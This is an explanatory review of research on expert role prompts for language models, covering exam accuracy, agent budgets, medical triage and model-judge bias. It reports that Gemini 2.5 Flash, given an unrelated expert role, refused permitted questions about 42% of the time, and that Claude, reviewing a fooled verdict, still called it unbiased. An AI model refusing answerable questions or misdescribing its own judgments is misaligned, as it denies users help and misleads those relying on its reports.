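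Accuracy did not clearly improve on any single task either. The largest change was on MedXpertQA, a set of medical questions, where the full profile lowered accuracy by 2.2 points (interval −4.5 to −0.3). That was one of 36 comparisons between the profile and the other prompts, and none remained significant after Kassis corrected for the number of comparisons within each task.

Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that created the profiles. The null result is more believable because Kassis had a reason to hope for a gain and fixed the questions and the planned comparisons before the main runs. The raw logs are private, however, so outsiders can't fully check the scores.

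### Finding the right expert

Zheng and colleagues found that roles from the question's own field beat roles from other fields by only 0.4 percentage points, or one more correct answer in 250. They could detect such a small difference because they tested 162 roles in four phrasings on 2,410 questions, which gave more than 1.5 million answers per model.

The newer models showed no benefit from matching the expert persona to the question's field. On GPQA Diamond, Basil and colleagues tested experts in the question's field, a neighbouring field and an unrelated one, and none significantly beat the baseline. Kassis compared matching and unrelated expert profiles across 40 SuperGPQA subfields. For example, the model answered the cosmology questions once as a cosmologist and once as a database researcher. Both types of profile scored 72.2% overall. On 60 questions, only one of the two profiles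 led to a correct answer, and these were split evenly, 30 each.

A mismatched role can still lower accuracy by making the model refuse to answer. When told it was an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused an average of 10.56 out of 25 times (42%), usually citing a lack of relevant expertise, which limited its accuracy to about 58% at most. The same could happen at a hospital whose system prompt says "You are a cardiologist" when a user asks about kidneys, so a deployer who wants a role is better off with one broad enough to cover the questions users will ask.

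Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose substantially when they chose the best of the 162 roles separately for each question. Choosing the best role requires knowing the correct answers, so this result doesn't show that a system without them could achieve the same accuracy. Suppose a model picks at random among four options, and each new role makes it pick again. Ten roles would then include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. Real answers vary much less than this from role to role, but with 162 roles, luck could still account for much of the increase.

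The benefit almost disappeared when the role was chosen in advance, which is the fair test. Zheng and colleagues tried picking the role whose wording was closest to the question. They also trained one classifier to recognise the question's field, which it did correctly 78% of the time, and another to predict the best roles directly. Most of these methods barely beat a random choice of role, and on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen they did worse.

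Chance could also explain some of the large changes that Basil and colleagues saw on single questions. Some questions became much easier under a given role and others much harder, and these changes mostly cancelled out in the average. But with only 25 attempts per question, a model with a true success rate of 50% under both prompts would still show a difference anywhere up to about 28 percentage points in either direction 95% of the time.

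Kassis measured this run-to-run variation by running 280 SuperGPQA questions three times. With the baseline prompt unchanged, the answers to 11.1% of the questions switched between right and wrong at least once. The matching profile's lead over the baseline was 1.8 points in the first run, 0.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third. Someone who tested a new role only once, on a few hundred questions, could easily have seen a gain like the one in the first run and kept the role.

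### Longer roles

If a short role does little, a deployer might try a longer one. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) wrote 12 roles at three lengths each. The shortest maths role was "You are a mathematician." The longest, at about 150 tokens, described a rigorous mathematician who double-checks every operation and watches for sign errors. Most of the models they tested were small open assistants with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

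In their comparison of lengths, accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest role and 66.3% with the longest. With more than 14,000 questions, chance does not explain a gap of that size. Their results for individual models, using roles matched to the subject, vary enormously:

| Model | No added role | Matched role |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% |
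| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% |

The two R1 models learned to write out their reasoning from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

Hu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Models acquire facts in their first, general training and learn to follow instructions later, so a role might make a model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. Consistent with this, they found that longer roles did more damage, as did roles given to models with more training in following system prompts. But they did not look inside the models to see whether recall was failing, so the explanation remains a guess.

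The scoring method may also explain the lower scores. Like Shi and colleagues, Hu and colleagues scored MMLU from the probabilities of the answer letters, not from written answers. A prompt that pushes a model towards one letter, or towards starting with a sentence, can therefore lower the score without any loss of knowledge. Llama's social science result seems to be an example. Its score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, and lost knowledge alone would not normally push a score below the 25% expected from guessing.

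For the social sciences and the miscellaneous subjects, Hu and colleagues used a description of a helpful assistant instead of an expert role. Those two groups account for all of Qwen's loss in the table. Scores on science and the humanities, which did have matching experts, were identical with and without the role. This conflicts with the comparison of lengths, where they report losses in all four groups. Their data are good evidence that a role can make a small model choose the wrong letter, but much weaker evidence that telling it that it is an expert makes it worse at recalling facts.

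They also tried moving the role between the system prompt and the user's message. For Llama, which has been trained extensively to follow system prompts, the role worked better in the system prompt, where it helped more on some tasks and hurt less on others. Placement made little difference for Qwen or Mixtral, a larger model.

Kassis's profiles are some 30 times longer than Hu and colleagues' longest roles but reduced accuracy much less, perhaps because Gemini 3.8 Flash is a stronger model and wrote out its reasoning. Across the nine tasks, a matching profile multiplied output tokens by 1.5 to 2.3 and the cost of a successful call by 2.2 to 4.5. Part of the added cost comes from processing the profile as input, and the rest comes from longer output. In the repeated SuperGPQA runs, the median answer used about 1,300 to 1,400 reasoning tokens with the profile and about 600 without, with nearly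 the same accuracy.

### When the model has tools and a budget

The length of a prompt matters more when a model works as an agent, running programs and reading their output over many turns. Kassis tested this on 60 problems from BioMysteryBench, each a question about anonymous biological data, such as gene sequences. The baseline solved 56.7% over three runs. When given the profile of a bioinformatician, the model solved 46.7%, a drop of 10.0 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 16.7).

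Most of this loss probably came from attempts running out of budget. Each attempt was limited to 35 minutes and 600,000 tokens, counting everything the model reread at each turn, and scored zero if it hit either limit. Under the baseline, 61 of 180 attempts hit a limit, compared with 88 with the profile.

A profile of median length has about 4,800 tokens, so sending it again on each of about 21 turns uses roughly 100,000. This is close to the difference in the first run, where attempts with the profile used on average 88,000 more tokens than attempts without it. Among the attempts in that run that finished within budget, the model solved 87.9% with the profile and 87.8% without. This doesn't prove that the profile didn't harm the model's reasoning, because the attempts that finish tend to be on easier problems, and the two prompts led the model to finish different sets of problems.

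The size of the loss is also uncertain. It was 11.7 points in the first run, 18.3 in the second and zero in the third. Some attempts may have started with software that an earlier attempt had installed on the same machine, and Kassis could not tell which. A deployer with a larger budget would probably see a smaller loss, but the profile would still use part of that budget at every turn.

### Using a role only where it helps

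Hu and colleagues got more favourable results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, where a model judge scores written answers from 1 to 10. They report that long expert roles raised scores in five categories, including science (+0.60) and extracting information from text (+0.65). Scores fell by 0.65 in coding and slightly in mathematics and the humanities.

These scores mix correctness with presentation, and each category has only ten questions. In the detailed results for Qwen, the gain in extraction is 0.20 instead of 0.65, and the loss in the humanities is 0.85 instead of 0.20. The margins on the coding scores, 0.58 without the role and 1.0 with it, are close to or larger than the change itself. One example shows how a role can spoil an easy problem. Without a role, Mistral correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. Given the role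 of a mathematician, it added 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes and answered incorrectly.

Hu and colleagues then built a method, called PRISM, that applies a role only to questions where it seems to help. It has five steps:

1. The model writes questions suited to each of the 12 roles.
2. It answers each question with the role and without it.
3. It compares the two answers twice, with their order swapped, and the role wins only if the model prefers that answer both times.
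4. A small network, the gate, learns to predict from the question alone whether the role would win.
5. A set of extra parameters, called an adapter, learns to produce the winning answers without the role in the prompt.

When a question arrives, the gate computes a number *R(x)* between 0 and 1, and the system answers with

$$p'(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{adapter}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } R(x) \ge 0.5 \\ p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

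The double comparison in step 3 replaced a simpler method in which the model scored each answer separately. Under that method, Mistral favoured the answers it wrote as a mathematician 68% of the time because it gave longer answers higher scores, even though the role lowered its maths score on MT-Bench from 9.05 to 6.10.

On Qwen, PRISM kept MMLU accuracy at 71.7% and raised the average MT-Bench score from 7.56 to 7.76. Its gate sent only about 6% of MMLU questions to the adapter, so the method protected factual accuracy mainly by leaving the role out. The gate was right in 68.8% of its training cases, and Hu and colleagues did not test the method on models above 8 billion parameters. If a deployer's users mostly ask factual questions, deleting the role would protect accuracy just as well with much less work.

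### Why some studies still find large gains

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues tested 20 general models in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (October 2026). Their prompt told the model that it was an expert, such as a mathematician, and asked it to use that expertise to think step by step. The largest gain, 44 points, was on AQuA, where Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 went from 23.2% with "Let's think step by step" to 67.3% with the role added.

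AQuA has five options, so 23.2% is barely above guessing. Yet the same model, with no role, scored 86.2% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic with numerical answers. It seems unlikely that Gemma needed the mathematician role to do simple algebra, so the scoring is a likelier cause of the low result. Khan and colleagues' program searched each reply for the first text that fitted the expected format, such as a capital letter from A to E, and could easily pick out the wrong text when a reply opened with its working. The role may have changed how Gemma laid out its answers more than how well it reasoned.

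The gains were smaller where the baseline worked properly. On GSM8K, adding the role and the step-by-step instruction changed the nine largest models' scores by between −1.4 and +3.6 points. Khan and colleagues also found big losses, including a drop from 73.2% to 40.0% for Microsoft's Phi-4 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. GPT-4.1 rose from 79.4% to 94.4% on the same test.

Kassis's experiment shows an even clearer false gain. On SuperGPQA, 27.9% of calls with the short baseline prompt failed at the first attempt because of errors on the model provider's side, compared with 1.2% of calls with the matching profile. Counting these failures as wrong answers would have given the baseline 54.0% and the matching profile 71.6%, a gap that could have been mistaken for a benefit of the expert profile. Kassis doesn't know why long prompts failed less often, but the profile from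 an unrelated field scored 71.9%, so subject knowledge wasn't the reason.

The studies therefore disagree less than they appear to. Roles helped a 2023 model on puzzles where it needed prompting to reason, and they can change whether a scoring program reads an answer correctly. They can also raise some of a judge's marks. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that expert roles earned higher marks for depth but lower marks for clarity. On factual questions that can be scored reliably, the average effect on capable general models is close to zero.

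### Roles, instructions and facts

At most, "You are a cosmologist" tells the model which field the questions come from, which can help it interpret an ambiguous word like "stacking". The tests above would mostly miss this benefit, because a good exam question makes its subject clear. But "Users will ask about cosmology" gives the model the same information without calling it an expert, and is less likely to make it refuse a question outside cosmology.

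An instruction such as "When you give a value for the Hubble constant, name the method used to measure it" tells the model what the answer must contain, which a role does not. Facts pasted into the prompt can also change what the answer contains. Neither requires telling the model that it is an expert.

Kassis's profiles contain such instructions. For example, the bioinformatician's profile requires the model to state which version of the reference genome it used. This could improve a real report, because omitting the version can make the result impossible to reproduce, but it can't raise the score on a multiple-choice question. A typical profile also has about 115 bullet points, only a few of which apply to any one problem.

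Narrower instructions have worked better. In SkillsBench, a 2026 benchmark by Li, Liu and colleagues that Kassis cites, agents completed a larger share of tasks when given written procedures for those particular tasks. Kassis suggests combining the two approaches by fetching only the parts of a profile relevant to the current question, which would also avoid most of the tokens a full profile uses, but did not test this.

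## Professional roles in models trained for medicine

The experiments in the last section gave expert roles to general models and tested them mostly on exam questions, where the roles made little difference. A model already trained in medicine might respond differently, and developers do give such models roles. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* documents a family of medical models built on the general model Gemma 3. Its sample code uses the system prompts "You are a helpful medical assistant" for a text question and "You are an expert radiologist" for an X-ray. Google's later *MedGemma 1.5 model card* warns that the model's training may make it more sensitive than Gemma 3 to the exact prompt.

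Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested one specialised model, Meditron-7B, and four small general models. Each of 600 medical questions came in five wordings, one of which told the model it was a physician. The scores are more mixed than Hariprasad's conclusion that this role consistently lowered accuracy. On the general models, the role scored below the original wording in 10 of 12 comparisons, but it gave Llama 3.2 its best score on one of the three tests. With the role, Meditron's accuracy rose from 4.0% to 29.5% on one test and from 4.0% to 33.5% on another. The role itself probably did not cause these gains, because the other three rewordings helped about as much. Meditron had continued pretraining on medical texts but no fine-tuning, and it presumably failed to give a valid answer letter under the original wording.

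### One sentence in five medical models

The most complete test of roles in specialised models concerns triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) changed one sentence in the system prompts of five medical models. Four were versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions are based on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter ones on Qwen2.5. The fifth model, MedGemma-27B, answered without written reasoning.

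The sentence added to the system prompt was "You are a" followed by a role. The roles were an emergency department physician, an emergency department nurse, and "bold" and "cautious" versions of the physician. One control used "helpful assistant" as the role, and the other left the system prompt unmodified. The task instructions were in the user's message and never changed. The temperature was zero, so random sampling should not explain differences between prompts.

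The model had to decide whether each patient should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The emergency cases were 1,466 patients whom an urban academic hospital unit saw between 2013 and 2020 for a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply). The other 201 cases described symptoms that called for routine care.

Abdullahi and colleagues also used 466 open-ended questions from PatientSafetyBench, a public dataset designed to elicit harmful advice, overconfident diagnoses, unlicensed medical practice, misinformation and bias. They added to each question that the user had no access to proper medical care and that a friend had said the idea was fine.

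### Measuring risk

Accuracy treats all wrong labels alike. In triage, sending a stroke patient home is usually much worse than sending someone with a cold to hospital, so Abdullahi and colleagues added two measures of risk:

$$\text{risk propensity} = \frac{\text{cases labelled emergency}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \text{risk sensitivity} = \frac{\text{over-triage errors}}{\text{under-triage errors}}$$

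Over-triage means giving a low-risk case an urgent label, and under-triage means giving a high-risk case a less urgent one. The ratio of over-triage to under-triage errors depends heavily on the mix of cases. A model that mislabelled 10% of the emergencies and 10% of the routine cases would make about 147 under-triage errors and 20 over-triage errors, a ratio of 0.14, despite being equally reliable on both. A ratio below 1 therefore doesn't mean that a model leans towards under-triage.

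Abdullahi and colleagues measured calibration by the expected calibration error, using the probabilities that the model gave to the three labels. They also reported a "consistency rate", the percentage of cases in which the label with the highest probability matched the label that the model wrote in its answer. For example, a case counts as a mismatch if the model gives routine care the highest probability but writes "C", the letter for emergency care.

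This differs from cross-prompt consistency, because a model could match on every case under both a nurse prompt and a physician prompt and still give different labels under the two.

### Gains on strokes, losses on routine complaints

The physician and nurse roles raised accuracy on the emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points and lowered calibration error by about as much. On the routine cases, they often lowered accuracy, by about 10 points, and made calibration worse. Abdullahi and colleagues call the losses "comparable" to the gains in their abstract, but by their figures the losses are about half as large.

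Agreement between the highest-scoring label and the written label changed less predictably. It rose by about 4 points for the 72-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT on emergency cases and fell by about 20 points for some smaller models on routine cases.

Abdullahi and colleagues report only a modest net improvement over all cases, but a 20-point gain on 1,466 cases and a 10-point loss on 201 would average to a gain of about 16 points. Either the typical gain was much smaller than 20 points, or their average gave the two sets equal weight.

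The routine result is also less precise because it comes from fewer cases. If a role switched one answer in five between correct and incorrect, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points either way for a 10-point loss across 201 cases, and about 2 points for a 20-point gain across 1,466 cases.

Some of the reversal could come from differences between the two sets other than urgency. The emergency set covers one group of related conditions at one hospital and includes vital signs and medical history, while the routine set comes from a different study and lists symptoms.

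The improvement in calibration adds little independent evidence, because higher accuracy can produce it without the model becoming any better at judging its own uncertainty. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 90% and is right 65% of the time. If a role raises accuracy to 85% and leaves confidence unchanged, the gap between them shrinks from 25 points to 5, and calibration error can fall by the same 20 points.

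### A shifted threshold

A simple explanation is that an emergency role makes the model more likely to choose the emergency label, regardless of the patient. In an example with invented numbers and only two labels, a model gives each patient an urgency score from 0 to 100 and recommends emergency care above a threshold. Among emergencies, 70% score above 50, 20% score between 30 and 50, and the rest score lower. Among routine cases, the shares are 5%, 10% and 85%. The role lowers the threshold from 50 to 30 but doesn't change any scores.

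| | Threshold 50 | Threshold 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies labelled correctly | 70% | 90% |
| Routine cases labelled correctly | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy on 90 emergencies and 10 routine cases | 72.5% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy on 10 emergencies and 90 routine cases | 92.5% | 85.5% |

The same shift raises accuracy by 17 points on the first group of patients and lowers it by 7 points on the second, though the model has learned nothing and ranks the patients exactly as before. In general, if a share π of the cases are emergencies, and the shift gains *g* points on emergencies and loses ℓ points on routine cases, accuracy changes by

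$$\Delta = \pi g - (1 - \pi)\,\ell$$

If the role raises accuracy by 20 points on emergencies and lowers it by 10 points on other cases, it improves overall accuracy only when more than a third of the patients are emergencies. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure, since a clinic could reasonably accept many unnecessary referrals to catch one more stroke.

Some of Abdullahi and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. If "emergency" is the correct label for every case in the stroke set, as seems likely, a model that gave every patient that label would score 100%. Higher accuracy on that set could therefore come from better recognition of strokes or from a greater tendency to call any case an emergency. The loss of accuracy on routine cases points towards the second.

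Medical roles raised the share of emergency labels in the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT by up to 21 percentage points, or about 350 of the 1,667 cases. If 20 of those extra labels went to routine cases and the other 330 to the stroke set, accuracy would fall by about 10 points on the routine cases and rise by about 22 points on the stroke set. The study reports similar gains and losses, although it doesn't attribute both to this model.

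The 72-billion-parameter version fits less well. Its ratio of over-triage to under-triage under the plain physician role was only 0.01, and it labelled a little under 70% of cases as emergencies. If the stroke cases are all emergencies and the others are not, it missed about 330 emergencies and sent only about three routine patients to emergency care. Needless emergency referrals could therefore have lowered its score on the routine set by at most two or three points. Any larger drop would have to come from confusing routine care with staying home.

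A direct test would be to check whether the role changes how the model ranks patients by urgency. Abdullahi and colleagues had the label probabilities needed for this but did not report such a test. They also did not try a primary-care physician role. If the explanation is right, that role should shift the threshold the other way, so the model would do better on routine cases but miss more strokes.

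Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, 2026) did separate how well models rank patients by urgency from the threshold at which they recommend emergency care, though they tested general models and did not vary the role. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. On 576 written cases, 64 of them emergencies, the models ranked patients very well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they assigned the emergency a higher probability 95–99% of the time.

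Their recommendations varied much more. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly built on GPT-5-mini, had caught only 48% of the emergencies in an earlier study of the same cases. Other models caught 94–100%, but also sent 12–28% of the non-emergencies to hospital. A prompt could therefore change many decisions even when a model ranks cases well. However, GPT-5-mini's probabilities implied that it could catch more than 48% at the same rate of false alarms, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

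### "Bold" and "cautious"

If a role can shift the threshold, a deployer might hope to set it with an adjective. Abdullahi and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't work:

| Model | Style with more emergency labels | Style that raised over-triage relative to under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-7B | Cautious | Cautious |
| HuatuoGPT-8B | Bold | Bold |
| HuatuoGPT-70B | Not reported | Cautious |
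| HuatuoGPT-72B | Cautious (0.72, bold 0.69) | Cautious (0.14, plain physician 0.01) |
| MedGemma-27B | Bold (0.87, cautious 0.85) | Bold (0.73, against 0.53) |

In three of the models, both adjectives produced more emergency labels than the plain physician role did. The share of emergency labels differed by at most 0.04, so the reversals between models might partly be noise. But a dependable control would have moved all the models in the same direction.

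A small change in that share can also hide a large change in which patients get the label. Under the same assumptions as before, the cautious version of the 72-billion-parameter model, which differed by one added word, sent about 43 of the 201 routine patients to emergency care, up from about three, but caught only about 20 more emergencies.

The adjectives "cautious" and "bold" are ambiguous, which may be part of the problem. A cautious physician might send every doubtful case to hospital, or might avoid calling something an emergency without firm evidence. A bold one might act at once, or might be comfortable telling a patient to wait.

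Yamin and colleagues removed this ambiguity by stating the trade-off. They told models, in ordinary language, how many times more serious it was to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. If a missed emergency costs $c_m$ and an unnecessary referral costs $c_u$, the cheapest policy on average is to refer whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds

$$t = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_m}$$

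If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referral is a 1/11 (about 9%) probability of an emergency. If an unnecessary referral is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, the threshold is about 91%.

Across seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, most models shifted their decisions in the requested direction. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the ratios closely over most of the range, while Claude models shifted less than requested, especially at the extremes. At ratios of five or ten, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no rise in unnecessary referrals. A change in threshold alone should have raised both, so the instruction seems to have made the model's decisions more coherent as well.

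GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to the stated costs when they answered without reasoning. Specialised models are often small, so they may have the same problem. Yamin and colleagues suggest asking the model only for a probability and letting ordinary software apply the threshold, so that the decision doesn't depend on the model following instructions about costs. A hospital can choose that threshold from a modest set of cases its own clinicians have reviewed. This also compensates for poor calibration, provided the model still ranks patients well and the relation between its probabilities and real outcomes stays stable.

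Instructions about how to reason can also change how urgently models advise people to seek care. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (2026) compared a default prompt with two that imitate human reasoning strategies, and found that in 88% of their errors the models recommended more urgent care than was needed. The better of the two new prompts raised correct self-care advice from 13.4% to 29.8%. Correct advice on emergencies fell from 100% to 98%, but the test had only two emergency cases, repeated many times, so the actual increase in missed emergencies could be quite different.

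### Traits and rules of conduct

A longer description can control a decision more firmly than an adjective can. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department with seven agents, all running on general models. The agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck, and a chair made the final decision. Bai and colleagues generated the case reports and risk assessments once and reused them in every run, changing only the prompts of the chair and its deputy.

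With no assigned style, the chair decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs. Rules for an autocratic chair to decide quickly and reject objections raised this to 93%, while rules for an avoidant chair lowered it to 2%. The rules mainly changed the timing of surgery, which remained the eventual plan in 100% of the autocratic chair's decisions and 88% of the avoidant chair's. The ranking of cases by how often the chair chose immediate surgery also stayed largely the same. The autocratic chair was inconsistent on only three cases, in all of which the neutral chair had never chosen immediate surgery. This is the pattern expected if the rules shifted the chair's threshold for operating immediately.

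Bai and colleagues then replaced the rules with descriptions of personality, such as "You are anxious by temperament". The autocratic chair operated immediately in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant one in 15%. The descriptions changed how soon the chair committed itself, but did not reproduce all the behaviour seen under the rules. Only 40% of the autocratic chair's plans had a fallback under the rules, compared with all of its plans under the personality description.

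These descriptions were several sentences long and spelled out motives, which probably explains why they had a clearer effect than "bold" or "cautious". Even explicit rules sometimes failed. Under its rules, the avoidant chair was supposed to prefer treatment without surgery, but it chose that in only 3% of runs and ordered more tests instead.

The experiment has no correct answers, so it can't show which chair made better decisions. It also doesn't show that every clinical role changes decisions. Bai and colleagues cite Stifini and colleagues' 2026 simulation of cancer case meetings, in which specialist roles changed GPT-5's language but not its decisions. Unlike "emergency physician", a specialty such as radiology or oncology implies no obvious preference for acting now or later.

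### What model judges and clinicians preferred

Besides checking which labels were right, Abdullahi and colleagues had three models rank the perceived quality of anonymised answers that the larger models wrote under different roles. The judges were GPT-5 and the two largest HuatuoGPT models, so two of them were ranking answers that included their own. The summary score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives an answer 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then averages these values over the questions.

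On the patient-safety questions, the judges ranked medical roles above the controls for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy. They often ranked cautious physician roles as safer than bold ones, even though "cautious" had no reliable effect on triage. They also preferred the medical roles' explanations in emergency cases, but this preference was weaker or absent in routine cases.

There are some exceptions to these averages. On questions about unlicensed medical practice, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.55 for helpfulness with no role and 0.52 as an emergency physician. The 70-billion-parameter model also scored higher on those questions with no role, for both helpfulness and safety. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that a professional role may encourage overconfidence. That is plausible when a model is told it is a physician and then asked to practise medicine, but the differences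 are small and each category contains only a fraction of the 466 questions.

The judges rarely agreed on individual cases. A majority picked the same top role only 43–53% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0 and 0.1. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Two people who each choose between two answers evenly would agree half the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.43 would require them to agree on about 71% of cases.

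Three clinicians compared pairs of answers to the patient-safety questions without knowing which role had produced which, and their average kappa was 0.43. Two had more than ten years' experience, the third had recently graduated, and all three co-authored the study. Abdullahi and colleagues describe this agreement as moderate, but it is based on only 16 responses for which the clinicians reported at least 50% confidence. For a single pair of clinicians, the 95% interval around 0.43 would run from roughly 0 to 0.9.

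The clinicians were much less sure about the quality of the reasoning in the triage answers. Abdullahi and colleagues report low confidence in 95.9% of these responses and did not calculate a kappa. The percentage may refer to cases instead of individual responses. If it referred to the 149 responses, clinicians would have had high confidence in only about six, and six responses cannot produce the 59.2% preference for medical roles that the study reports at 50% confidence or above. If at least one clinician was unsure on 47 of 49 cases, the figure would be 95.9%.

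Abdullahi and colleagues gave clinicians 25 pairs in which all three model judges preferred the medical role and 25 in which all three preferred the non-medical one, so clinicians who fully agreed with the judges would have chosen the medical role half the time. On patient safety, the clinicians preferred it in 77.5% of responses with at least 50% confidence, and in 83.0% of those with at least 70%. Abdullahi and colleagues take this as support for the judges, but unless the confident responses came mostly from the first 25 pairs, the clinicians must have disagreed with the judges in at least a quarter of those responses.

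## How stated roles and format rules change depth, clarity and length

Giving a model a role can change its written explanations even when it doesn't change its exam scores, because answers to open questions can vary in content, terminology and length. The experiments that measured these changes used general models, so they are only indirect evidence about specialised ones.

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao and colleagues assembled 1,140 open questions for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question with a neutral system prompt, with a one-sentence role such as "You are an expert economist", and with longer role prompts from a library of 38. Either a text search chose the longer prompt, or another language model chose it from the search's shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored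 each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without information about which prompt had produced it.

| System prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Relevance | Safety | Clarity | Up to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral baseline | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.749 | 4.693 | 4.896 | 3.952 |
| One-sentence role | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.728 | 4.626 | 4.716 | 3.957 |
| Longer role, picked by search | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.725 | 4.780 | 4.514 | 3.922 |
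| Longer role, picked by a model | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.780 | 4.809 | 4.550 | 3.911 |

The longer roles that a model picked raised depth by 0.285 points, about half a standard deviation, and lowered clarity by 0.346. The one-sentence role moved each by about 0.18. Accuracy hardly changed. Baseline clarity was close to the maximum of 5, so it had almost no room to rise.

Safety improved only with the longer roles and fell slightly with the one-sentence role, so the gain probably came from something in the longer prompts other than naming a profession.

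Overall, the baseline averaged 4.390 and the best role condition 4.382, with no detectable difference between them. That average gives depth no extra weight, so a deployer who cares much more about depth than clarity could reasonably prefer the role.

Differences by field were also small. The best role condition scored higher than the baseline in medicine (4.457 vs. 4.394) and psychology (4.445 vs. 4.389), but the baseline scored higher in law, finance, science and technology.

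The type of question may matter more than the field. On 850 questions asking for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the role raised the average by 0.027. On 284 questions asking for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, it lowered the average by 0.116. With effects of this size, the role helps overall only if more than about 81% of questions ask for advice. The share would be well below that for an assistant that mostly explains cosmology or engineering.

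Roles also made the answers substantially longer, as did Kassis's profiles, which used many more tokens. Xiao and colleagues read the answers and found more caveats, specialist terms, structured recommendations and background. These additions could make an answer more informative or only make it sound more expert, and a model judge's depth score can't fully separate the two.

### What a judge rewards in an expert answer

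The same problem affects an early and influential result in favour of roles. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, had GPT-3.5 write a paragraph describing the ideal expert for each instruction, then answer as that expert. On 500 sampled instructions, GPT-4 preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer 23%.

The expert answers averaged 138 words, compared with 108 for the ordinary ones. GPT-4 was instructed to give one overall score covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and "level of details", so extra detail counted directly toward the score. It was given the question and the two answers, but no reference answer to check them against.

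The expert answers did add some real detail. For example, the one about the structure of an atom added isotopes and the forces that hold the atom together, though it left out how many electrons the shells can hold. The description of the physicist had already mentioned those forces, so it served partly as a list of topics to cover. With only a generic instruction to answer as an expert in the field, the average length stayed at 109 words.

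*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested the method on six general models with 750 reasoning questions. Accuracy rose by an average of about 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). This is consistent with GPT-4's preference, because a judge can prefer fuller answers even when they are no more accurate.

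A judge without a reference answer can check claims only against its own knowledge, and it may not check them at all. Technical terms and citations often accompany correct answers in training text, so a model may have learned to treat them as signs of quality.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 pairs of true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions. They had a language model add invented citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the false answers and leave the true ones plain. In a separate test, the false answers were assertive and the true ones tentative. The table shows how often each judge still picked the true answer.

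| Judge | Invented citations and jargon | Same, after a warning | Assertive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

With the invented citations, Gemma did no better than chance. Not knowing the facts can't explain most of this, because the same judges did well in the assertiveness test, which used questions from the same source. The citations may have misled the judges more than the jargon did, but the test can't separate the two effects. An expert role would usually add jargon without inventing citations, so it probably affects a judge less.

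The warning, which described the bias before the judge saw the answers, corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors. Asking Claude to review its verdict afterwards corrected only 28. In the review, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called its original verdict unbiased.

Model judges also respond to labels and layout. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18% when a label naming an expert as the author moved from one answer to the other. Xu and colleagues had removed the most obvious cue of this kind by deleting openings such as "As a physicist specializing in atomic structure". In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges chose answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content 73–97% of the time. Two human annotators did so 57% of the time on the same 30 pairs.

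Some of these cues affect stronger judges less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a judge with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.547 on a measure of bias towards padded answers, while the strongest judges scored about 0.13.

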